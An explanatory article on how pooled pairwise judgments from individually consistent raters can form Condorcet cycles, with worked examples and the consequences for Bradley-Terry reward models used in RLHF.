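# How pooling consistent annotators can produce intransitive aggregate comparison probabilities

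## Background: comparison probabilities, transitivity and reward models

When people compare options two at a time, the group may have no consistent order of preference even if each person does. Most may prefer A to B, most may prefer B to C, and most may still prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this the Condorcet paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it for majority votes. Such cycles can also appear in the data used to train language models. Developers collect large numbers of comparisons from many people and usually summarise them with a single scale of quality, which cannot represent a cycle.

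### Comparisons, rankings and pooled probabilities

In a pairwise comparison, a rater (often called an "annotator" or "labeler" in machine learning papers) says which of two options is better. Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of the statistical methods, that people find it easier to compare pairs than to rank a list. Pairwise comparisons don't measure how good a rater thinks the options are in absolute terms, so two raters can give identical answers even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all.

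Cattelan's main example comes from the Vienna University of Economics, where researchers asked 303 students which of six European universities they would prefer for a period abroad. Six universities make fifteen pairs. Between London and Paris, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference.

A rater who ranks all the options from best to worst can answer each comparison by picking the higher-ranked option. These answers are transitive, meaning that if the rater prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Three options give three comparisons and eight possible patterns of answers. Six of these patterns match a ranking, and the other two are circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. As the number of options grows, patterns that contain a circle soon outnumber those that match a ranking. With five options, only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns match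 a ranking.

With many raters, the pooled probability P(A over B) is the probability that a rater drawn at random from the population prefers A to B. If raters must choose, P(B over A) is 1 − P(A over B). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) builds its survey of the field on this quantity, which is the only input to most of the training methods it covers. Because the pooled probability is a property of the population, a finite panel gives only an estimate of it. Among the Viennese students who expressed a preference, 67% chose London over Paris, and a different 303 students would have given a slightly different figure.

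Suppose 45% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The first and third groups rank A above B, so P(A over B) = 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

### Weak stochastic transitivity

Ordinary transitivity does not apply to a comparison probability like 0.70, because 30% of the raters disagree. The usual minimal version for probabilities is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that, for any three options A, B and C, if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A over C) is also at least 1/2. Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that this amounts to a ranking with possible ties, if "preferred with probability at least 1/2" is read as "at least as good as".

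The condition holds if and only if each option can be assigned a numerical utility such that A's utility is at least B's exactly when P(A over B) is at least 1/2 (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026, *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*). It therefore depends only on whether each probability is at least 1/2, and not on how far the probability is from 1/2.

Because of the words "at least", the condition also applies when raters are evenly split. Suppose they split evenly on A against B and on B against C, and all prefer C to A. The condition then fails, even though no majority prefers A to B or B to C.

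In a snack experiment reported in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026), subjects chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity because all three probabilities are above one half and fit the ranking KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks. Moderate stochastic transitivity also requires the probability of choosing KitKat over Fruit Snacks to be at least the smaller of the other two, and the data satisfy this because 61% is above 58%. They violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that probability to be at least the larger of the two, 84%.

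### Two kinds of consistent rater

A consistent rater may have a fixed ranking and follow it without error, always giving the same answer to the same question. A rater can also be consistent by having fixed utilities, numbers for how much they value each option, but answering with noise. More often than not, such a rater picks the option with the higher utility, and they err most often when the two utilities are close.

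*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the standard model of such noise, in which each rater has their own utility for each response to a prompt. When a rater compares two responses, a random disturbance shifts each utility up or down, and the rater picks the response with the higher total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with one long tail), the probability of picking one response over another is a logistic function of the difference between their utilities.

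A noisy rater can give contradictory answers without having contradictory preferences. Suppose a rater's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0. The rater then prefers A to B with probability 0.62, B to C with probability 0.62, and A to C with probability 0.73, which is well above the 0.5 that weak stochastic transitivity requires. If the noise is independent across questions, the three answers still form a cycle about 21% of the time. A cycle in one rater's answers is therefore weak evidence that their preferences are cyclic, and testing this requires asking the same questions repeatedly.

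Psychologists have long had to distinguish these cases within individuals. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a brain-imaging study, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) compared a model in which a person's ranking changes from moment to moment but every answer follows the current ranking with one in which the person has a fixed preference and makes errors. They reanalysed data from 30 participants, who had each made 200 choices between lotteries. The model with a fixed preference and errors performed best for eight people, and the model with changing rankings for six. Seven more fitted models that allow intransitive preferences, and the data on the other nine were inconclusive. Both kinds of variation seem to occur in people, though the study is small.

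The distinction also applies to groups. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, observe that many respondents who answer each question once produce data of the same form as one respondent who answers each question many times. A person whose ranking changes between occasions corresponds to a population whose members hold different fixed rankings. In both cases, choices vary because rankings differ, not because anyone makes an error. Si illustrates the resulting ambiguity with a 60% share for A over B, which could mean that every person picks A with probability 0.6, or that 60% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B.

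### The Bradley-Terry model

Weak stochastic transitivity alone says very little about the probabilities themselves. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2015 paper by Shah and colleagues, proved that neither it nor the moderate version permits meaningful estimation of them. Anyone who wants to predict comparisons needs more structure, and the most common choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a score s and makes the probability depend only on the difference between scores:

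P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 1/2, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The older Thurstone model has the same form but uses the normal cumulative distribution function instead of the logistic function.

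A single set of scores always satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, and the proof takes two lines:

- P(A over B) ≥ 1/2 means s(A) ≥ s(B), and P(B over C) ≥ 1/2 means s(B) ≥ s(C).
- So s(A) ≥ s(C), and therefore P(A over C) ≥ 1/2.

Transitivity hardly depends on the logistic curve. As Toyoda notes, the ordering of the scores is enough, so the Thurstone model is transitive too. The logistic curve adds an exact prediction for the third pair. If raters prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1 and B to C at odds of 3 to 1, the Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds and predicts 6 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 0.86. Any other probability is a misfit, even if it preserves the order.

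Fitting scores to real comparisons therefore requires compromise. In the Vienna data, Cattelan's Thurstone fit gives London a score of 0.982 and Paris 0.561, which puts the probability of London over Paris at 0.66, very close to the share of students who chose London. But the same fit places Barcelona slightly above St. Gallen (0.333 against 0.325), although St. Gallen won their direct comparison by 144 to 134. Because the scores are fitted to all fifteen pairs at once, the fit can reverse a narrow result on one pair to match the other fourteen better. These data contain no majority circle, so the reversal is an ordinary result of fitting one-dimensional scores.

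### From comparisons to a trained language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system on people's preferences, for tasks where nobody can write down the goal as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. People watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers fitted a reward function to those choices with the Bradley-Terry formula and trained the system to maximise the predicted reward. They described the choices as "the human's judgments", as if one person had made them all, though contractors gave the answers. To allow for mistakes, they assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random.

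*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that became the template for chatbots. OpenAI first trained GPT-3, a language model, to imitate answers that people had written. A team of about 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons. OpenAI pooled all the comparisons to train a scalar reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number.

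The training rule follows directly from the Bradley-Terry formula. For each comparison, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response))

where x is the prompt, r is the reward model's output and σ is the logistic function from the formula above. The loss falls when the preferred response gains on the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It also warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

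In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses that score highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. The strength of this penalty matters because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, under strong optimisation even a small gap between two scores can move a large amount of probability from one response to the other. A small error in the reward model can therefore have a large effect on which responses the language model gives.

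The reward models in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) are still trained on this objective, with data that come from many sources and often from other language models acting as judges.

The loss does not depend on who gave each label. If 70 of 100 raters prefer one response to another, the training data contain the same 70 to 30 split as if one person had answered the question 100 times and wavered. Formally, the procedure finds the scores that make the labels most likely, assuming that a single noisy Bradley-Terry rater gave them all. Si describes the same practice in economics, where researchers fit pooled choices as if they came from one "representative agent". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity and the absence of annotator effects among the Bradley-Terry assumptions, and says that these assumptions are often violated in practice.

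How much this matters depends on how much the raters differ. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high. Agreement would be about that high if two raters with identical tastes each independently picked the better response with probability 0.84 on every pair, or if two error-free raters were drawn from a population that split 84 to 16 on every pair. Reward models trained on some contractors' labels predicted the other contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose labels they were trained on, which suggests that the contractors had a good deal in common. But OpenAI had picked them with a screening test and given them detailed instructions, and a wider public would probably differ more.

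One noisy rater with fixed scores cannot violate weak stochastic transitivity. But the labels come from many raters, each with their own scores or ranking. If every rater is consistent, how far can their pooled probabilities be from any that a single consistent rater could produce?

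## How consistent raters produce a cycle when pooled

Pooled probabilities may not fit any ranking, even when every rater is consistent. Three groups of raters, each with its own ranking, are enough to produce this result, as adding their shares shows. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, describe such mixtures of transitive orders as a common explanation for comparison data that contain cycles.

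### Three rankings

This example has three responses, A, B and C, and three types of rater. Raters of the same type share the same ranking or the same utilities. The ABC raters rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, the BCA raters rank them B, C, A, and the CAB raters rank them C, A, B. All three rankings go round the same loop from different starting points. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses this population to compare training methods for language models, and varies the group sizes.

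Let the ABC raters have share a1, the BCA raters a2 and the CAB raters a3, so that the shares add up to 1. Nobody makes errors. Each pooled probability is then the total share of the types that rank the one response above the other:

- P(A over B) = a1 + a3 = 1 − a2, because only the BCA raters put B above A.
- P(B over C) = a1 + a2 = 1 − a3, because only the CAB raters put C above B.
- P(C over A) = a2 + a3 = 1 − a1, because only the ABC raters put A above C.

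So A beats B if a2 is below 1/2, B beats C if a3 is below 1/2, and C beats A if a1 is below 1/2. All three hold exactly when every share is below 1/2. The result is a majority cycle, a loop of options in which more than half of the raters prefer each option to the next. This population cannot produce a loop in the other direction, because every share would have to be above 1/2.

If one type has more than half of the raters, the majority in every comparison follows that type's ranking. With 60% ABC raters and 20% of each other type, the pooled probabilities are 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C and 0.40 for C over A, which fit the ranking A, B, C. If exactly half of the raters are ABC raters and both other types are present, A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie, so there is no full cycle. Weak stochastic transitivity still fails, because at least half of the raters prefer B to C and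 at least half prefer C to A, but fewer than half prefer B to A. Okahara and colleagues list this pattern alongside the full cycle as a typical form of violation.

In the textbook case, the shares are equal, so each comparison splits two to one and all three pooled probabilities are 2/3. With three options, no pool of consistent raters can make all three exceed 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses these numbers to introduce the paradox.

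Equal shares aren't necessary, though. In the population introduced earlier, with shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, every share is below 1/2 and the cycle appears again:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first option | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | ABC (45%) and CAB (25%) | 0.70 |
| B over C | ABC (45%) and BCA (30%) | 0.75 |
| C over A | BCA (30%) and CAB (25%) | 0.55 |

Given the probabilities for A over B and B over C, weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least 0.50, but it is 0.45. A single Bradley-Terry rater who preferred A to B at odds of 7 to 3 and B to C at odds of 3 to 1 would prefer A to C at odds of 7 to 1, a probability of 0.875, which is much further from 0.45 than the 0.50 minimum is.

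### Different people in each majority

The cycle is possible because the majority in each comparison is made up of different raters. Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, includes this in the definition of the paradox, which can arise when "the various majorities are composed of different persons". No rater in the example belongs to all three majorities, since anyone who did would have circular preferences.

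Transitivity requires raters to prefer A to C only if they prefer both A to B and B to C. In the example, only the ABC raters, 45% of the population, hold both preferences. The CAB raters, who help A beat B, and the BCA raters, who help B beat C, all prefer C to A. So the majorities of 70% and 75% share only 45% of the population, which is too few for A to beat C. Larger majorities would have to overlap more. If 80% preferred A to B and 80% preferred B to C, at least 60% would hold both preferences, and A would beat C.

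Each type of rater is on the winning side of two comparisons and the losing side of one. If ABC raters made up 60% of the pool, they would win all three. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, mention theorists who welcome cycles as a protection for minorities against the tyranny of the majority.

Asking several people about each pair does not remove the cycle. Suppose a developer shows each pair to three raters drawn at random and keeps only the majority answer. The probability that the label favours A over B rises from 0.70 to 0.78, B over C from 0.75 to 0.84, and C over A from 0.55 to 0.57. Voting filters out individual mistakes, but these raters make none, so the vote just amplifies each majority.

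A single rater could compare responses by a similar vote, taken across attributes instead of people. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) presents a model in which each option has a score on several attributes, and the option that scores higher on most of them wins. A football team, for example, has separate strengths in attack, defence and endurance. Each attribute gives a transitive order, but the vote across attributes can cycle. A rater who judged responses this way could therefore have circular preferences, whereas the cycle in the 45/30/25 population arises even though every rater is consistent.

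### Condorcet's paradox in probabilities

Condorcet published his example in 1785, in an essay on probability and voting. Barnett translates the passage in *The French Connection*, a history of voting theory for mathematics students. There are 60 voters, of whom 23 put A first, 19 put B first and 18 put C first. All 23 of A's supporters prefer B to C. Of B's 19 supporters, 17 prefer C to A, and of C's 18 supporters, 10 prefer A to B. So A beats B by 33 votes to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. The winners' shares of the vote are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.58.

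Condorcet's electorate includes rankings that the three-type population does not. Of his 60 voters, 50 rank the candidates ABC, BCA or CAB. The other ten rank them BAC or CBA, and the pooled votes still produce a cycle. How many such voters there can be without breaking the cycle depends on the whole mix of rankings.

He also observed that no contradiction can arise if one candidate has more than half of the first-place votes. In the three-type population, each type puts a different option first, so this is the condition derived above.

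Condorcet treated a vote as a judgment, possibly mistaken, about which candidate really was better. He therefore took a cycle as a sign of uncertainty among the voters and proposed to resolve it by dropping the result with the weakest majority. In the 45/30/25 population, this means dropping C over A (0.55) and keeping the ranking A, B, C. This repair would be sensible if the raters were all trying to judge the same fact. If each rater got every comparison right with the same probability above 1/2, the pooled probabilities would follow the true order, and a cycle could only be a sample cycle, which appears by chance in the votes of a finite panel and disappears as more raters are added. The 45/30/25 population has a population cycle, which is present in the true pooled probabilities, so adding raters only makes it more certain.

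According to Barbaro and Kurella, the paradox then fell into obscurity for nearly 150 years, until the economists Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow revived it around 1950. Psychologists and statisticians know the same result as a violation of weak stochastic transitivity. If raters must choose between two options, a pooled probability of at least 1/2 means that at least as many raters prefer the first option as prefer the second. Pooled probabilities therefore satisfy weak stochastic transitivity exactly when the majority relation, with ties allowed, is transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that a violation cannot show that anybody's own preferences are intransitive, because majority rule can produce cycles from transitive preferences.

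The definition involves only three options at a time, but it is enough to detect longer cycles when there are no ties. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If most raters prefer C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If most prefer A to C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

### One person in changing states

The "population" can be a single person. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, describes a doctoral student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. Jim starts to doubt her rationality because, out of 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the business library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times.

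Her explanation is simple. She teaches in a different building on each of the three days, and she always picks the meeting place nearest to her classroom:

| Day | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

If A is the alumni centre, B the library and C the coffee shop, the rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB in equal shares, but they vary by day instead of by person. The adviser follows the same rule every day, and distances from any one classroom cannot form a cycle.

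The adviser never gives circular answers in one sitting, so her answers would have been transitive if Jim had offered all three pairs on one day. Her choice probabilities nevertheless form a cycle. A noisy rater with fixed utilities sometimes gives circular answers in one sitting, even though that rater's choice probabilities have a clear order. Counting circular answers within individual sittings is therefore a poor way to tell whether the pooled probabilities cycle.

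The story's second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These figures satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but someone who always picks the nearest place could not produce them. Such a person would be nearer to A than to B and also nearer to B than to C on at least 80% of occasions, so they would choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The second adviser therefore cannot be choosing by distance alone, whereas Jim's adviser may be perfectly consistent despite his cyclic record.

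### Scores instead of rankings

One might suspect that the trouble comes from rankings, and that raters with proper numerical scores in their heads would avoid it. An example in Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, rules this out. Three people score three responses, and each person prefers whichever response they scored higher:

| | A | B | C | Resulting ranking |
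|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | C, A, B |
| Person 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | B, C, A |
| Person 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | A, B, C |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | |

A person drawn at random prefers A to B with probability 2/3, B to C with probability 2/3 and C to A with probability 2/3.

The three responses have the same average score, however, so averaging the people's scores would have produced a tie, and averages can never form a cycle. The cycle appears because a comparison records which score is higher but not by how much. Person 3's preference for A over C, a gap of 2, counts as much as Person 1's preference for C over A, a gap of 1.

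Averaging scores relies on the assumption that one person's 9 means the same as another's, but Person 3 gives high scores to everything. Comparisons don't need this assumption, which is a good reason to collect them, but they also don't record the size of the gaps between scores, which would have determined the order.

### How few types are enough

If all raters are of one type and make no errors, they share the same ranking, so pooling them cannot produce a cycle. Pooling Bradley-Terry raters of one type cannot produce a cycle either, and Makhijani and Ugander prove the same for any noise that is independent and identically distributed across options. The difference between two such noise terms is symmetric around zero, so the option with the higher utility wins more than half of the time.

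The nine scores in the table show why the phrase "the same distribution" matters. Suppose a single rater's score for A is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, for B 1, 6 or 8, and for C 3, 5 or 7, each drawn independently. The rater then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 5/9. Munos and colleagues use the same numbers but treat A, B and C as three language models (or "policies") whose answers vary in quality. A single rater who ranks all nine answers in one fixed order would then find that A beats B more often than not, as B does C and C does A. So comparisons between models can cycle even when comparisons between individual answers do not.

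#### Two types without errors

If a pool contains two types of error-free rater in unequal numbers, the larger type has more than half of the raters and decides every comparison, so a majority cycle is impossible.

Suppose instead that the raters divide equally between two rankings of the responses, A, B, C and B, C, A. They all prefer B to C, and they tie on the other two pairs. As in the earlier example with two ties, weak stochastic transitivity fails although there is no majority cycle.

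Of the 15 possible pairs of different rankings of three options, six fail like this when raters are evenly split between the two rankings. These are the pairs that disagree on exactly two of the three comparisons. One extra rater on either side removes the failure, because that side's ranking then has the majority on every comparison.

#### Two noisy types of equal size

Now let both types answer with Bradley-Terry noise. One type has utilities u and the other has utilities v, and each makes up half of the population. The pooled probability is

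P(A over B) = ½ σ(u(A) − u(B)) + ½ σ(v(A) − v(B))

where σ is again the logistic function. This is at least 1/2 when

σ(u(A) − u(B)) ≥ 1 − σ(v(A) − v(B)).

The logistic curve is symmetric, so 1 − σ(x) equals σ(−x), and the right-hand side becomes σ(v(B) − v(A)). The curve also always rises, so the inequality holds exactly when u(A) − u(B) ≥ v(B) − v(A). Rearranged, this is

u(A) + v(A) ≥ u(B) + v(B).

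The majority therefore prefers the response with the higher sum of the two types' utilities. Ordering responses by a single number is always transitive, so two Bradley-Terry types of equal size can never produce a cycle. The proof uses only the fact that the curve is symmetric and always rises. Okahara and colleagues assume both properties for a wider family of models that includes Thurstone's, so the result holds for any model in that family if both types use the same curve.

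The sums determine the order but not the probabilities. Suppose one type of rater has utilities of 4, 0 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other has 4, 4 and 0. The pooled probabilities are 0.74 for A over B, 0.74 for B over C and 0.98 for A over C. These fit the ranking A, B, C, but from the first two, the Bradley-Terry model would predict only 0.89 for A over C.

#### Two noisy types of unequal size

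A cycle can occur once the two types differ in size. Suppose 64% of raters have utilities of 1.76 for A, 0.88 for C and 0 for B, and answer with Bradley-Terry noise. The other 36% have the opposite ranking, B, C, A, and follow it almost without error.

| Comparison | Probability among the 64% | Probability among the 36% | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.853 | about 0 | 0.546 |
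| B over C | 0.293 | about 1 | 0.548 |
| C over A | 0.293 | about 1 | 0.548 |

All three pooled probabilities are above 1/2, so they form a cycle. The cycle remains even if the smaller group makes a few errors, as it does with utilities of 10 for B, 5 for C and 0 for A. The pooled probabilities are then about 0.546, 0.545 and 0.545.

Suppose the responses differ only in length, with A long, C medium and B short. Most raters mildly prefer longer responses. They can tell long from short fairly reliably, but often miss the difference between long and medium. A minority always picks the shorter response, however small the difference. When two responses are close in length, the majority's votes split, so the minority's votes decide the result and the shorter one wins. The longer one wins when the lengths are far apart, because the majority then mostly votes together and outnumbers the minority.

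A group that favours an option with probability p gives it a net lead of 2p − 1, multiplied by the group's share of the population. The 36% always give their side a lead of 0.36. On A against B, the 64% give A a larger lead, 0.64 × 0.706 = 0.45, so A wins. On each of the other two pairs, they give their side a lead of only 0.64 × 0.414 = 0.26, so the 36% win. The 64% need a utility gap of more than about 1.27 to win a pair. The gap between A and B is 1.76, while the other two gaps are 0.88 each.

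The cycle thus comes from a difference in decisiveness between the two groups. If the 36% had the larger group's utilities in reverse, and so were equally hesitant, the larger group would win all three comparisons. It would also win all three if its members stopped making errors. This cycle requires noise in the larger group's answers, unlike the one in the 45/30/25 population, where there is no noise.

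Even a small minority can produce a cycle if the other raters are close to indifferent. Suppose 10% of raters always rank the responses B, C, A, and the other 90% follow a Bradley-Terry model with utilities of 0.30 for A, 0.15 for C and 0 for B. The pooled probabilities are then 0.517 for A over B, 0.516 for B over C and 0.516 for C over A. Cycles of this kind are weak. With one fully decisive group and one Bradley-Terry group, no choice of group shares and utilities raises all three probabilities above about 0.547. These cycles would also be easy to miss in practice, because a pair needs about 470 comparisons before a true probability of 0.546 is two standard errors above one half.

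## How strong a pooled cycle can be

A cycle's strength is the size of its smallest majority. With three options and consistent raters, that majority can be at most two thirds, however many types of rater there are. Three groups of equal size can reach this limit.

### The two-thirds ceiling

A loop of three options consists of three claims: A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. No ranking agrees with all three, because it would have to put A above itself. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each agree with two of the claims, and ACB, BAC and CBA each agree with one.

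If a rater is drawn at random, the expected number of claims they agree with is the sum of the three pooled probabilities. So

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) = 1 + L

where L is the share of raters who rank the options ABC, BCA or CAB. L cannot exceed 1, so the sum cannot exceed 2, and the smallest of the three probabilities cannot exceed 2/3.

In the 45/30/25 population, L is 1, and the majorities of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.55 add up to exactly 2. Changing the group sizes can strengthen the weakest majority only by weakening another. The majorities among Condorcet's 60 voters were 33, 42 and 35, which add up to 110, or 1.83 per voter. This is below the limit of 2 because ten of the voters held other rankings.

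The formula also gives the smallest share of raters who must hold one of the loop's own rankings for a cycle to occur. The three probabilities in a cycle are each above 1/2, so they add up to more than 1.5, which requires more than half of the raters to hold one of these rankings. If all three probabilities are 0.60, the share must be at least 80%.

Noise in the raters' utilities does not raise the limit on how strong a pooled cycle can be. A Bradley-Terry rater's noisy utilities always rank the options, so the rater's choice probabilities match those of a mixture of rankings. This holds even if the rater draws new noise for every question, because each pooled probability concerns only one pair. Regenwetter and colleagues credit the general result to Block and Marschak, who showed in 1960 that mixtures of rankings and random utilities without ties produce the same comparison probabilities.

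### Longer loops

A ranking can agree with at most n − 1 of the n claims in a loop of n options, so the weakest probability is at most (n − 1)/n. Usiskin (1964) gave this limit in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* and noted that it is easy to reach. One way is to divide the raters equally among the n rankings that follow the loop from different starting points.

With ten options, this population prefers each option to the next with probability 0.9. The first option beats the third with probability 0.8 and the fourth with probability 0.7. It ties with the sixth and loses to the tenth, which 90% of the raters prefer. A cycle can therefore have near-unanimous agreement at every step if it includes enough options.

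Any three of these ten options still obey the two-thirds limit. If every pair of options has a majority above two thirds, no three options can form a cycle. Longer cycles are also impossible, because the options in a longer cycle without ties always include three that form a cycle themselves.

This guarantee fails if some pairs are missing. Suppose raters divide equally among the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, and a developer discards every pair on which fewer than 70% of raters agree. The raters split evenly on A against C and on B against D, so the developer discards those two pairs. The remaining four pairs have majorities of 75% and form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A.

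### The triangle inequality

Since P(C over A) is 1 − P(A over C), the limit of 2 on the sum can also be written as

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality, and it implies that P(A over C) is at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1. In the 45/30/25 population, this lower bound is 0.70 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.45, which equals P(A over C), so C's lead over A is as large as the other two majorities allow.

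The same inequality applied to the reverse loop gives P(A over C) ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C), because a consistent annotator who prefers A to C must also prefer A to B, B to C, or both. This form makes the name "triangle inequality" easier to understand, since the direct distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance through B.

Neither the triangle inequality nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. The 45/30/25 population satisfies every triangle inequality but violates weak stochastic transitivity. The second adviser in Regenwetter and colleagues' story satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but violates a triangle inequality. His 90% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 70% for A over C fit the order A, B, C, but 0.90 + 0.90 − 0.70 is 1.10, which exceeds the limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings can produce them. Someone with the fixed ranking A, B, C could produce them by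 making errors, but would have to err three times as often when comparing the best option with the worst as on either of the closer pairs, which would be odd.

### The linear ordering polytope

The triangle inequality also has a geometric meaning. With three options, P(A over B), P(B over C) and P(C over A) are the coordinates of a point in a cube with sides of length 1. A population that agrees on one ranking sits at a corner: ABC is (1, 1, 0), BCA is (0, 1, 1) and CAB is (1, 0, 1). Six of the eight corners represent rankings, and the other two, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), represent cycles.

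A mixed population is a weighted average of corners. The 45/30/25 population is 0.45 × (1, 1, 0) + 0.30 × (0, 1, 1) + 0.25 × (1, 0, 1) = (0.70, 0.75, 0.55). The set of all such averages is the linear ordering polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners are the rankings. For three options, it is the cube with the two circular corners cut off, and the triangle inequalities describe the two cuts. With more options, the polytope has one dimension for each pair, and it is still the set of all tables of comparison probabilities that mixtures of rankings can produce.

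For up to five options, a table belongs to the polytope if and only if its entries are proper probabilities and satisfy all the triangle inequalities. There are 20 of these inequalities for five options. With six or more options, every mixture still satisfies them, but so do some tables that no mixture can produce.

Suppose there are six responses, A, B, C, X, Y and Z. Every rater prefers Y and Z to A, X and Z to B, and X and Y to C, and the raters split evenly on every other pair. These probabilities satisfy all 40 triangle inequalities for six options, but no group of consistent raters could produce them. A rater who preferred both A to X and B to Y would have circular preferences, with Y above A, A above X, X above B, and B above Y. The same goes for any two of the preferences A over X, B over Y and C over Z, so a consistent rater can hold at most one of them. The probabilities of these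 three preferences can therefore add up to at most 1, but the even splits make them add up to 1.5.

The full list of conditions grows very quickly with the number of options. Regenwetter and colleagues report 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* mentions doubts that anyone will find a manageable list for every number of options, because the related "linear ordering problem" is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method for it is known. For a handful of options, a computer can do without the list and search directly for a mixture of rankings that matches a given table.

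### How much room there is for cycles

Weak stochastic transitivity excludes two smaller cubes with sides of 1/2 from the unit cube, one for each direction of the loop. Each has a volume of 1/8, so cyclic tables fill 1/4 of the unit cube. The triangle inequalities exclude two pyramids of volume 1/6 each, so the polytope fills the remaining 2/3.

In any mixture of rankings, the three probabilities sum to at most 2. Within the small cube where all three exceed 1/2, their excesses over 1/2 therefore sum to at most 1/2. The points that satisfy this limit form a pyramid of volume (1/2)³/6 = 1/48, and the two cycle directions together give 1/24. Mixtures of rankings therefore reach one sixth of the cyclic region, and cycles fill one sixteenth of the polytope. The cycles in the other five sixths of the cyclic region are too strong for any pool of consistent raters to produce.

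These fractions give every table equal weight, which no real population does, so they do not estimate how often cycles occur. They do show that the mixture model rules out many possible tables. With five options, the polytope fills only 5% of the space of possible tables, a figure Regenwetter and colleagues cite in reply to the economists Loomes and Sugden, who had called the model "difficult to reject". Tables in the polytope that also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity fill only 2.88% of the space, so tables with cycles take up roughly two fifths of the polytope, far more than with three options.

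### When each option's value varies independently

The two-thirds ceiling can be reached only when a rater's opinions of different options are linked. In the 45/30/25 population, for example, someone who ranks A first always ranks B second. If each option's value varies independently of the others, the ceiling is lower.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018) illustrate this with three investment portfolios in *Predictably intransitive preferences*. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. B always pays $3 million. C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A pays more than B with probability 2/3, B pays more than C with probability 2/3, and C pays more than A with probability 5/9. They call this cycle the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, after the mathematicians who described it in 1959.

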